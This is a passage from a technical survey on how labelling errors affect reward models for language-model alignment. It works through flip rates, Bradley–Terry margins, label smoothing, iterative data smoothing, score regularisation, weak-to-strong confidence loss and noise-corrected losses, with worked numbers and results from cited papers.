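$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon, \qquad q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

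The second form shows that flips multiply every preference's distance from an even split by $1-2\varepsilon$. This factor is positive as long as the flip rate is below one half, so the majority's choice stays the same. If 90% prefer A and 30% of labels flip, A still wins 66% of the recorded votes. But the log-odds, the margin a perfectly fitted model would learn, shrink from 2.20 to 0.66.

| Flip rate | Recorded share for A | Log-odds | Log-odds if the true score difference doubles | Labels needed on a nearly even pair |
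|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 2.09 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.34 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 25× |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why smaller margins may not matter. Choosing the best of several responses depends only on their order, so any reward function that ranks them in the same order as the true one will pick the same winner, even if its probabilities are badly off.

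The last column shows how random flips increase the number of labels needed to find the majority's choice. That number grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ when opinion is nearly even. It grows faster on lopsided pairs, about 16-fold at $p = 0.9$ and a 30% flip rate, but those pairs need few labels to begin with. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect of noise in a simulation. Even for a method that assumes uniform random flips, the relative error in the estimated parameters rose from 0.289 with 20% of labels flipped to 0.634 with 40%.

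### Why a single score no longer fits exactly

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, then A leads C by 4.39 and should win 98.8% of the time. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins only 69.5% of its recorded comparisons with C, or log-odds of 0.82. The other two pairs have log-odds of 0.66 each, which sum to 1.33, so no set of scores for A, B and C can match all three figures. A response's recorded win rate cannot exceed 70%, however much better it is, so the log-odds level off at 0.85.

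If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when neighbouring scores are 0.50 apart. The model then predicts 62% for the adjacent pairs, compared with 66% in the data, and 73% for A against C. The ranking is still correct. With enough labels, it always will be if every response is compared with every other equally often, because Bradley–Terry then ranks responses by total wins, and flips shrink all the expected totals towards the average by the same factor.

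Uneven comparisons remove this guarantee. Suppose A's true score is 4.4 above C's, D is 2 above C, and B is 2 above D, so B is 4 above C and 0.4 below A. The dataset compares only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With clean labels, the fitted scores converge to the true ones. With 30% of labels randomly flipped, A ends up 0.82 above C, while B ends up 0.63 above D and D 0.63 above C, which puts B 1.26 above C. The model now ranks B over A, and more labels on the same three pairs would only make this wrong ranking more certain. Direct comparisons of A and B would help correct it. This example fits each score as a separate number, whereas a network is less exposed to the problem because it also links responses through the features they share.

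### Averaging when each pair has one label

When each pair has a single label, errors can average out only across pairs. If labelers usually prefer the clearer explanation, thousands of labels train the reward model to score clarity higher, and the wrong labels among them only weaken that effect.

The newest support for this comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They ask how much true reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if it may move only a limited distance $K$ from the model it started as, measured by KL divergence. The answer is that the gain grows roughly as

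$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

and the same form holds whether the labels are perfect or follow the Bradley–Terry model with independent randomness. Noise changes the constant in the lower bound.

The proof relies on averaging. With $M$ comparisons, about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses can each be compared once with every other, and each response is scored by the share of its comparisons that it wins. For 300,000 comparisons, that means about 775 responses, each in about 774 comparisons. The worse response may win any single comparison, but a share based on several hundred comparisons is reliable, and the response with the highest share is on average almost as good as the true best.

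Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary practice. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them so that each response appeared in only one comparison. They then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the noisy version, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, yet the gains followed the same trend. The network had evidently combined information from different responses. Aouad and colleagues think more samples are needed before noise of this size averages out.

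The logarithm in the formula strengthens the case for leaving noise alone. With a 30% flip rate, 300,000 labels carry at most as much information as 48,000 clean ones. If this were the only effect of the noise, the loss under the formula would be about 8% of the achievable gain, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ falls from 3.55 to 3.28. This calculation is rough, but it shows how a large loss of information can have a small effect when data are plentiful.

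### Reversing labels on purpose

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Shen and colleagues, who reversed random labels in four public datasets in 2024. The datasets were HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues), UltraFeedback, a set of votes from Chatbot Arena (LMSYS), and SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept with 30% of the labels reversed.

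| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages overstate how much the models retained, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of that peak. A model that kept 95% of the peak would have an accuracy of 66.5% and retain more than four-fifths of its gain over chance. Keeping 78.9%, as Llama2-7B did on HH-RLHF, would mean an accuracy of about 55% and a loss of about three-quarters of that gain. The chat version of Llama2-7B kept far more, perhaps because its developers had already tuned it with human feedback, including part of HH-RLHF.

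The accuracy losses on HH-RLHF are also larger than simple averaging would suggest. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of that dataset, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy. Flipping 30% of labels leaves at most 16% of the information, so accuracy on HH-RLHF should have dropped fairly little, but it dropped the most for three of the four models. Memorisation may account for some of the difference, since a network can learn errors from flipped labels but not from missing ones.

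In another respect, the experiment was harsher than real conditions, because the researchers added errors to datasets that already contained some. If 20% of the original labels were wrong at random, reversing a random 30% of all labels would bring the total to 38%. A model that still performs well with 38% of its labels wrong would gain little accuracy from correcting the original 20%. This is probably the best argument against expensive cleaning, but it assumes that the original errors resemble the artificial ones.

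The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, much as the formula implies. They moved faster for models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and the researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may have been noisier from the start. They found the same robustness on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, although most of their models did too poorly on its harder chat and reasoning questions to show any effect.

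The drop in calibration error that Shen and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback is weaker evidence than it seems that random errors average out. A model that matched the flipped labels exactly would be underconfident, giving 66% to a response that 90% of people prefer. The flips reduced the error only because the original model was so overconfident. Shen and colleagues also warn that a model that always predicts the average label has no calibration error, even though it cannot rank responses.

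More recent experiments find a similar pattern, with clearer harms. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Accuracy dropped only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped, and an 86-million-parameter model stayed above 61% accuracy until 30% were flipped. Margins were more sensitive, and the average margin halved at 16.3% flips for that model and at 32.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model. By the formula, log-odds should halve at a flip rate of 25% on close pairs and about 19% on a pair that splits 90 to 10, so the larger model stayed more confident than the labels justified. Flips also made the models rely more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed, so a model trained on pure noise still had a consistent preference for longer responses.

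In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, where labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced the standard Bradley–Terry loss with one designed for graded labels, and corrupted the labels in two ways.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, replaced at random |
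|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The scores in the middle column stay within four points of the clean result and do not fall steadily. Each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors had no overall direction, although Afsharrad and colleagues call these shifts systematic. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The results show that a model can tolerate imprecise judgements of how strong a preference is, but they provide little evidence about errors that all go in the same direction.

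Replacing labels at random is the harder test, though it is milder than its percentages suggest. Three of the seven possible labels favour the response the annotator preferred, three favour the other, and one is a tie, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of clear preferences. The model's score still fell from 0.843 to 0.757, losing a quarter of its advantage over chance. On RM-Bench, another reward model test, the same corruption lowered the score less, from 0.654 to 0.629. Each condition had only one run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

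### When some pairs attract more errors

Annotators guess most often on close pairs, where mistakes do less harm because the two responses are similar in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton simulated this with an annotator that chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in gold reward and $\beta$ controls how careful the annotator is. They varied $\beta$ so that between 5% and 38% of 40,000 labels were wrong.

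This noise suits Bradley–Terry better than uniform flips do. The log-odds are $\beta\,\Delta r$, so they still add up across pairs, and a lower $\beta$ only rescales the scores. With unlimited data, the ranking would be perfect. With 40,000 labels, however, the responses that the reward models picked from 500 candidates had lower gold reward as errors increased. Bradley–Terry did better than the alternatives when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, a simple classifier that predicts from one response alone whether it won its comparison did better. Sun and colleagues thus support the claim that order is what matters, but also show that the choice of loss affects results at realistic error rates.

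Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that ambiguous labels also did harm in a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons, reported in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the true preference probability in 10% to 80% of the comparisons with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. The resulting labels are wrong half the time on average, so these shares correspond to flip rates of 5% to 40%. By the formula, the right answer remains the majority answer throughout. But regret, the true reward lost by following the learned scores, rose with the share of ambiguous pairs and varied more between runs.

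The same paper explains why errors in the learned scores matter less when preferences are clear. If the best response is far better than the others, the scores can be quite inaccurate and still rank it first. Luo and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times the squared error of the scores raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no guarantee of clear preferences) towards 1 (very clear preferences). With a squared error of 0.01, that term is 0.22 when $\alpha$ is 0 and approaches 0.01 as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

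Wu's second experiment is harder to reconcile with this view. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, but this time chose either the pairs with the widest margins or those with the narrowest. The reward model was largely unaffected when the clear pairs were reversed, but nearly destroyed when the close ones were. In the second case, the smaller model's preferences flipped on 40% of pairs, near the 44% produced by reversing half of all labels at random. Sun and colleagues' simulated annotator was also least reliable on close pairs, but was never wrong more than half the time on any of them. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, so most labels in that group were wrong. That explains why averaging failed, but not why it failed so much more badly on close pairs than on clear ones.

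DPO also seems to be less robust. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label was flipped depended on the example. As flips increased, DPO and its variant SimPO rapidly became less accurate at telling chosen from rejected responses.

### What the errors and the data have to be like

Random errors average out only if the flip rate is below one half on each kind of pair, since a low average can hide a group of pairs on which most labels are wrong. Errors must also be symmetric, meaning equally likely in both directions. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of the votes for it become votes for the longer one because annotators mistake length for quality, and no errors occur the other way. Only 18% of the labels are wrong, yet the shorter answer's share falls to 42%, so it loses, and collecting more labels would make this wrong result more likely.

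Errors must also be independent to average out. If the errors in any two labels have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million labels is no more precise than the average of ten independent ones. Evidence suggests that real annotators' errors are often correlated.

The comparisons have to overlap. Luo and colleagues treat responses as points in a network and comparisons as the links between them, and they require that no part of the network be almost cut off from the rest. Option 3 was almost cut off in this way in the three-option example of Zhu and colleagues.

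Finally, the argument relies on ranking accuracy, which ignores the size of the differences between scores. In the example with three responses, A's lead over C was originally twice its lead over B. After 30% of the labels are flipped, the recorded log-odds for the two pairs differ by only about a quarter, and rescaling the scores cannot restore the original proportions. This matters when a policy trains on the scores themselves, because their size determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards the best response.

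## The view that reward models should be kept from becoming overconfident

A reward model trained on definite choices keeps widening the gaps between its scores for as long as training lasts, and the size of those gaps affects the policy trained on the scores. Several methods limit this growth to keep any single mistaken label from producing an extreme score, without identifying which labels are wrong.

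### Label smoothing

The simplest method changes the training target. Ordinary training gives the recorded choice a target of 1. Label smoothing, which researchers first used for image classifiers, gives it a soft label such as 0.9. For a target $t$ and margin $m$, the loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L} = -t\log\sigma(m) - (1-t)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - t$$

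The gradient is zero when the model's probability equals the target $t$, which happens at a margin of $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$. For a target of 0.9, that margin is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the loss pushes any larger margin back down. With a target of 1, the gradient is never zero at a finite margin, so the loss keeps pushing the margin up.

| Target | Margin at which training stops |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
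| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 1 | No limit |

Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers behind DPO, applied this to preference pairs in a 2023 note on conservative DPO. If a small share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed, the target becomes $1-\varepsilon$. In DPO the margin comes from the policy's probabilities, so limiting the margin also limits how far a pair can move the policy away from the reference model. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for $\beta$, the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one can grow by a factor of at most $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. If the whole change falls on a chosen response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each token's probability grows by only about 12% on average.

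*Would I Lie To You?* (2024) trained language models to predict rewards and used conservative DPO to keep this extra training from damaging their writing. The researchers found that conservative DPO kept the policy within a fixed distance of the reference model while nudging it towards better responses. However, the limit applies only to the relative probability of two responses, so the loss does not prevent both probabilities from falling by the same factor.

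A target of 0.9 makes sense for an isolated pair if everyone agrees on the better response and 10% of labels are reversed, because a recorded choice is then right 90% of the time. But a reward model also learns from what many pairs have in common, and across those pairs smoothing adds to the noise. A recorded share $q$ of votes becomes an average target of $0.8q + 0.1$, as if someone had reversed another 10% of the labels at random. If annotators' errors have already reduced a unanimous preference to 90%, smoothing lowers it to 82% and cuts the reward margin from 2.2 to 1.5. A loss corrected for a known flip rate instead widens the margin to undo the effect of the errors.

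Smoothing does not stop memorisation either. If 100 pairs share one pattern and 10 of them are mislabelled, training with targets of 0.9 brings the shared reward difference to about 1.5. Each mislabelled pair then contributes a gradient of 0.72 against the pattern, and each correctly labelled pair contributes 0.08 in its favour, the same nine-to-one ratio as with hard labels. A network can still learn features that reproduce the mistakes, but it stops once it gives the wrong response a 90% chance of being preferred, whereas hard labels would push it towards certainty.

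### Iterative data smoothing

Label smoothing fixes its targets before training. The iterative data smoothing of Zhu and colleagues changes them as the model learns. The first epoch uses the recorded labels. At the end of each epoch, the algorithm moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_t + \beta\,\sigma(m_{t+1})$$

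Here $y_t$ is the label in epoch $t$, and $m_{t+1}$ is the pair's margin after the model's update. The learning rate is $\alpha$, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, sets how far the labels move. The team used $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ and $\beta = 0.7$ for its language-model experiments. The following figures show how a label that starts at 1 would change with $\beta = 0.7$ if the model's prediction stayed the same.

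| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Label in epoch 2 | Label in epoch 3 | Label in epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

In the bottom row, the model's prediction differs from the annotator's choice. One update takes the label below one half, so from the second epoch on, the target favours the other response. By the fourth epoch, the annotator's choice accounts for less than 3% of the label.

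The method treats rare and frequent comparisons differently because training changes the scores of two responses faster the more often they are compared in the dataset, but changes every label at the same rate. The scores of a frequently compared pair match the observed votes before the labels have changed much. If a pair is rarely compared, its label moves towards the model's starting prediction of 0.5 before the scores have changed much.

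For a single pair with freely adjustable scores that start out equal, and with small steps, the update rule gives a final margin that satisfies

$$\sigma(m) + \frac{\beta}{k}\,m = \hat\mu$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the share of votes for one of the responses and $k$ is the speed at which the pair's scores move. This is the condition for the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared margin, and the penalty weakens as comparisons accumulate. Suppose labels move ten times as fast as scores for a pair with one comparison. With a thousand comparisons, the scores move a hundred times as fast as the labels. If 73.1% of the thousand votes favour one response, the margin ends at 0.95, close to the 1.0 that the ordinary loss would give. For the single comparison it ends at 0.05, where the ordinary loss would drive it to infinity. In the three-option example, option 3 would thus stay near its starting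 score while option 1 rose above it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that all the scores would eventually become equal if the procedure never stopped, which would make the stopping time critical. But their proof appears to update every label with the model's probability that the first response wins, even when the label records a vote for the second. The published algorithm updates each label with the model's probability of the choice that label records, and the scores then stop changing wherever they agree with the labels.

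The guarantee for frequent pairs requires labels to move so slowly that $\beta$ times the number of epochs stays far below 1, but with a $\beta$ of 0.7 this product is already 0.7 after one epoch. If the method works with language models, it is probably because a model's predictions after one epoch are already more reliable than single labels.

### What the smoothing experiments found

The first test simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, with $\beta$ set to 0.001. Both the ordinary loss and a more cautious method, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score, led to overfitting. With iterative smoothing, the loss on new comparisons kept falling until training converged. The team ran this simulation only once per setting.

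In the experiment on Anthropic's dialogues, ordinary reward models overfitted after one or two epochs, while the loss of the smoothed models kept falling. Larger models gained more from the later epochs, perhaps because they estimated the new labels more accurately.

For the policy experiments, Zhu and colleagues used the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss, which made the comparison fairer by giving the ordinary method the benefit of early stopping. Even so, the gold reward of the policy trained on the ordinary scores began to decline within a few thousand steps, while the other policy's continued to rise. On Reddit summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed little in loss or accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed substantially. Accuracy on test pairs evidently does not always reflect differences between reward models that affect the policy.

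All the training labels in these experiments followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the noise in each label was independent of the noise in the others. Independent noise suits a method that replaces single votes with a prediction based on many votes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute to overfitting and overoptimisation, but their experiments did not include such bias.

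When labels are biased, the method can prevent the model's mistakes from being corrected. Suppose the first epoch teaches a reward model that longer answers usually win, and it gives a concise answer a 10% chance. An annotator sincerely preferred the concise answer, but the method lowers its label from 1 to 0.37. The next epoch still raises the concise answer's chance, but more weakly, because the label starts 0.27 above the prediction instead of 0.90, and the new label still favours the longer answer. If the annotator had misclicked, the same change to the label would correct an error. The algorithm has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

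Zhu and colleagues found that unsuitable labels could damage a model, so at the end of each epoch they restored the version with the lowest validation loss. This helps if the damage raises the validation loss. But if the same annotators labelled both the training and validation sets and tended to prefer longer responses, the version that had best learned this tendency could have the lowest loss.

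They also tried a variant that keeps the original labels but gives less weight to pairs where the model has little confidence in the recorded choice. A pair's weight reaches zero when that confidence, averaged over past epochs, falls to one half. In theory the true scores are a stable outcome of this variant, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse than the original algorithm and also overfitted.

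### Soft labels in a commercial model

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model with 111 billion parameters, describes the same problem. Cohere found that reward models memorised heavily and that performance collapsed in a second epoch over the same data. This effect is much stronger than the loss of two or three points that Verhoeven and colleagues measured after three epochs, although they trained only a small set of added parameters.

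Cohere's solution was to train in two stages, making one pass through a different dataset in each. The first stage used about 4 million samples that Cohere considered lower quality, relabeled with the combined predictions of a group of reward models, called an ensemble. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples and a peak learning rate 13 times lower. Some of its labels reflected how strongly people preferred a response, and others came from ensembles. When an ensemble's label conflicted with the human annotation, Cohere moved the sample to the first stage. The most trusted samples had a fixed target of 0.999, or 0.5 if annotators had judged the responses equal.

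A target of 0.999 barely limits confidence. It allows a score margin of up to 6.9, and at a margin of 3 the gradient is 0.046, compared with 0.047 for a hard label. The target of 0.5 for ties has a larger effect, because a forced choice between equally good responses would have pushed their scores apart. So Cohere keeps the model confident on the data Cohere trusts and lowers confidence mainly where it has reason to doubt the preference.

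The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and averaged 72.3% on RMB. Cohere used it to train language models, evaluate them and filter data. The report does not compare it with a version trained on hard labels, so it is unclear how much the soft labels contributed to these scores. The relabelling, the separation by quality and the single pass over each set could all have helped.

### Keeping the average score near zero

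Another approach leaves the labels alone and penalises the scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, begin with the way a reward model computes a score:

$$r(x,y) = \lVert W\rVert \cdot \lVert h(x,y)\rVert \cdot \cos\psi$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers by which the network represents the prompt and response just before its final layer. $W$ contains the weights of that layer, the double bars denote the length of a vector, and $\psi$ is the angle between $W$ and $h$. When Hong and colleagues trained models from the Llama and Qwen families, the length of $W$ stayed close to 1, but the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved increasingly far apart, much more on some pairs than on others. They argue that this uneven growth in distance is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar responses.

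Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds the squared average score of each training batch to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl[r(x_i,y_{c,i}) + r(x_i,y_{r,i})\bigr]\right)^2$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two pairs with scores of 5 and 3 and of 1 and −1 have an average of 2, so the penalty is $4\lambda$. A pair with scores of 50 and −50 adds nothing to the sum, despite its margin of 100.

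The penalty depends only on the midpoint of each pair's two scores, so unlike label smoothing, it does not limit margins directly. Over many random batches, its expected value is $\lambda$ times the sum of the midpoints' squared mean and their variance divided by $B$, so it keeps the midpoints close to zero and to one another. The Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on midpoints, because adding a constant to both scores leaves the margin unchanged. The penalty can therefore affect confidence only by changing the network's hidden states. Hong and colleagues report that the lengths of these hidden states varied less with the penalty.

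The main experiment used 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, labeled by a gold reward model. The team tested on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models, and found better robustness in all four combinations. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a public dataset of synthetic preferences. Its accuracy on the more complex tasks in RM-Bench was more than 5% higher than with the plain loss. A policy trained on the new scores gained 7% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, and its responses were 40% shorter.

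The shorter answers suggest that the penalty reduced the reward model's reliance on length, and the results support using it to help reward models generalise to new responses. But the training preferences came from models, and the researchers did not add errors to them, so the results do not show how well the penalty works when human labels contain mistakes.

The benefit may also depend on the setting. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty on the summed scores of each pair, with weights from 0 to 0.1, but left it out of the default training method.

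### Raising confidence instead

Limiting confidence may be the wrong approach if the model is more capable than the people who label its data. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training large models on labels from smaller ones. The small model stood in for a human who supervises a more capable system. They measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels could be recovered. If the small model scores 60%, a large model trained on correct labels scores 80%, and one trained on the small model's labels scores 65%, the share recovered is 25%.

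Their auxiliary confidence loss mixes the weak model's label with the strong model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1:

$$t = (1-w)\,p_{\text{weak}} + w\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[p_{\text{strong}} > \tau\bigr]$$

The threshold $\tau$ is set so that half of each batch falls on either side, and the weight $w$ rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the weak model gives an answer a 20% chance of being right and the strong model gives it 70%. With a weight of 0.75 and the strong model's prediction rounded up to 1, the target is 0.80, so training raises the strong model's confidence. Iterative data smoothing uses nearly the same formula but without rounding, so the target would be 0.575 and training would lower that confidence.

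On 22 language classification tasks, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the difference in model size was largest. It also reduced how often the strong model copied the weak one's mistakes. With smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Heavier weight decay and dropout gave no significant improvement.

The reported gains were for those classification tasks. On the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models, ordinary training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the strong model was much larger than the weak one, accuracy often began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The strong model had not yet seen any pair twice, so it must have been learning regularities in the weak model's errors. Training for a single epoch therefore does not prevent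 this kind of overfitting.

Burns and colleagues got better results with reward models by first training the strong model to predict the text of all the responses, ignoring which ones people preferred. This raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment, which they could identify only by looking at the correct labels, brought the share to between 30% and 40%.

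*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested the confidence loss on preference data. With a weight of 0.2, it slightly improved GPT-2 models on comparisons of how harmless responses were. Reversing the roles of label and prediction in the ordinary loss helped more consistently. The ordinary loss pulls a prediction of 0.9 down towards a label of 0.55. In the reversed loss, the gradient on the margin is proportional to the label's log-odds, which are 0.2 for a label of 0.55 and 2.2 for a label of 0.9, so a label near 0.5 has little influence.

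*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) combines the ordinary and reversed losses according to the weak model's confidence. It measures confidence on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (certainty), where a label of 0.9 scores 0.53 and a label of 0.55 scores 0.01. By November 2025, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used the original confidence loss as one of several baselines for a newer method.

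These refinements need labels that come with probabilities. A model produces these probabilities automatically, but a human annotator usually records only a choice, which does not show whether it was easy to make.

Favouring the model's own judgement also has a drawback. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested an approximation of the confidence loss by training GPT-4o-mini on two answers to each question, one from a weak teacher and one from the strong model itself. Accuracy improved, but the model picked up less of the style that the teacher was meant to pass on. Trusting the stronger model may be sensible for a mathematics problem, which has a correct answer that the model may already know, but when the task is to learn what people like, the model's judgement may be what the labels should change.

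### Where lower confidence helps and where it does not

Halving every reward score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Developers who want to lower confidence by the same proportion everywhere can more simply raise that penalty, so a useful method has to reduce unreliable score differences more than reliable ones.

Label smoothing prevents overconfidence on an isolated pair, whose margin would otherwise grow without limit. Where there are enough similar pairs to establish a preference, it mostly lowers confidence that is justified. If 99% of people prefer one response, a target of 0.9 cuts the fitted margin by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.1. If 55% prefer it, the margin falls by only a fifth, from 0.20 to 0.16, although annotators guess mostly on close pairs like this one. A single label on a pair that divides people evenly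 should have a target of 0.5, but smoothing gives it 0.9, the same as every other label.

Smoothing also doesn't correct labels that favor the wrong answer. If annotators share a habit that gives the longer answer 58% of the votes when most people would prefer the shorter one, smoothing lowers the average target to 56.4%. The target still favors the longer answer, so a policy trained for long enough will still learn to write at length.

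Smoothing can create a wrong ranking even from clean labels, because it changes the shares of votes in the same way as random flips. In the earlier example with four responses, the dataset compared only A with C, B with D, and D with C. Targets of 0.9 shrink A's lead over C from 4.4 to 2.1 and B's lead over C from 4 to 2.8, so the model ranks B above A.

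## The view that the loss should be corrected for labelling errors

Random flips and label smoothing both pull preferences towards an even split. If developers know how often annotators record the wrong choice, they can change the loss to counteract this pull, so that training on noisy labels has the same average effect as training on clean ones. With the right flip rate and enough labels, this would put the better response A back above response B in the earlier example, where a 30% flip rate had reversed them.

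The idea of correcting the loss for labelling errors is older than reward models. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites a result that even mild, symmetric noise can make a linear classifier perform nearly as badly as random guessing. It builds on earlier work that corrects the loss when the noise level is known.

### Recovering the clean loss

Write $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss when the recorded choice has margin $m$. Suppose annotators reverse each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The aim is to find a new loss $\tilde L$ whose average over the possible flips equals the loss on the intended label. If the intended choice has margin $m$, the recorded choice has margin $m$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-m$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The same holds with the two responses swapped, which gives two equations:

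$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde L(m) + \varepsilon\,\tilde L(-m) = L(m), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde L(-m) + \varepsilon\,\tilde L(m) = L(-m)$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $\tilde L(-m)$ and leaves

$$\tilde L(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Natarajan and colleagues worked out the general form of this correction for classifiers in 2013, with a separate error rate for each class, as described in *Peer Loss Functions* (2019). In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied it to preference pairs and called the result robust DPO. The same formula works for a reward model, with the margin computed from the model's scores.

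For this particular loss, $L(-m) = L(m) + m$, so both label smoothing and the correction reduce to the ordinary loss plus a straight line:

$$\text{smoothed: } L(m) + \varepsilon m \qquad\qquad \text{corrected: } L(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

Smoothing penalises wide margins and the correction rewards them. With a flip rate of 10%, the losses are as follows.

| Margin of the recorded choice | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
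|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 4.51 | 5.63 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.93 | 2.38 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.62 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.25 |

Suppose a reward model scores the intended winner 5 higher than the loser. With a clean label, the ordinary loss would be 0.007. If one label in ten is wrong, the corrected loss is −0.618 when the recorded label is right and 5.632 when it is wrong. The average is 0.9 × (−0.618) + 0.1 × 5.632 = 0.007, the same as with a clean label. On these noisy labels, the ordinary loss would average 0.51 and the smoothed loss 0.91.

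The correction also changes the margin that training converges to. If a share $q$ of many recorded votes favours one response, the corrected loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which exactly reverses the effect of the flips. For example, if 90% of people prefer a response and 10% of labels flip, the recorded share is 82%. Ordinary training then leads to a margin of 1.5 and smoothing to 1.1, while the correction restores the true margin of 2.2.

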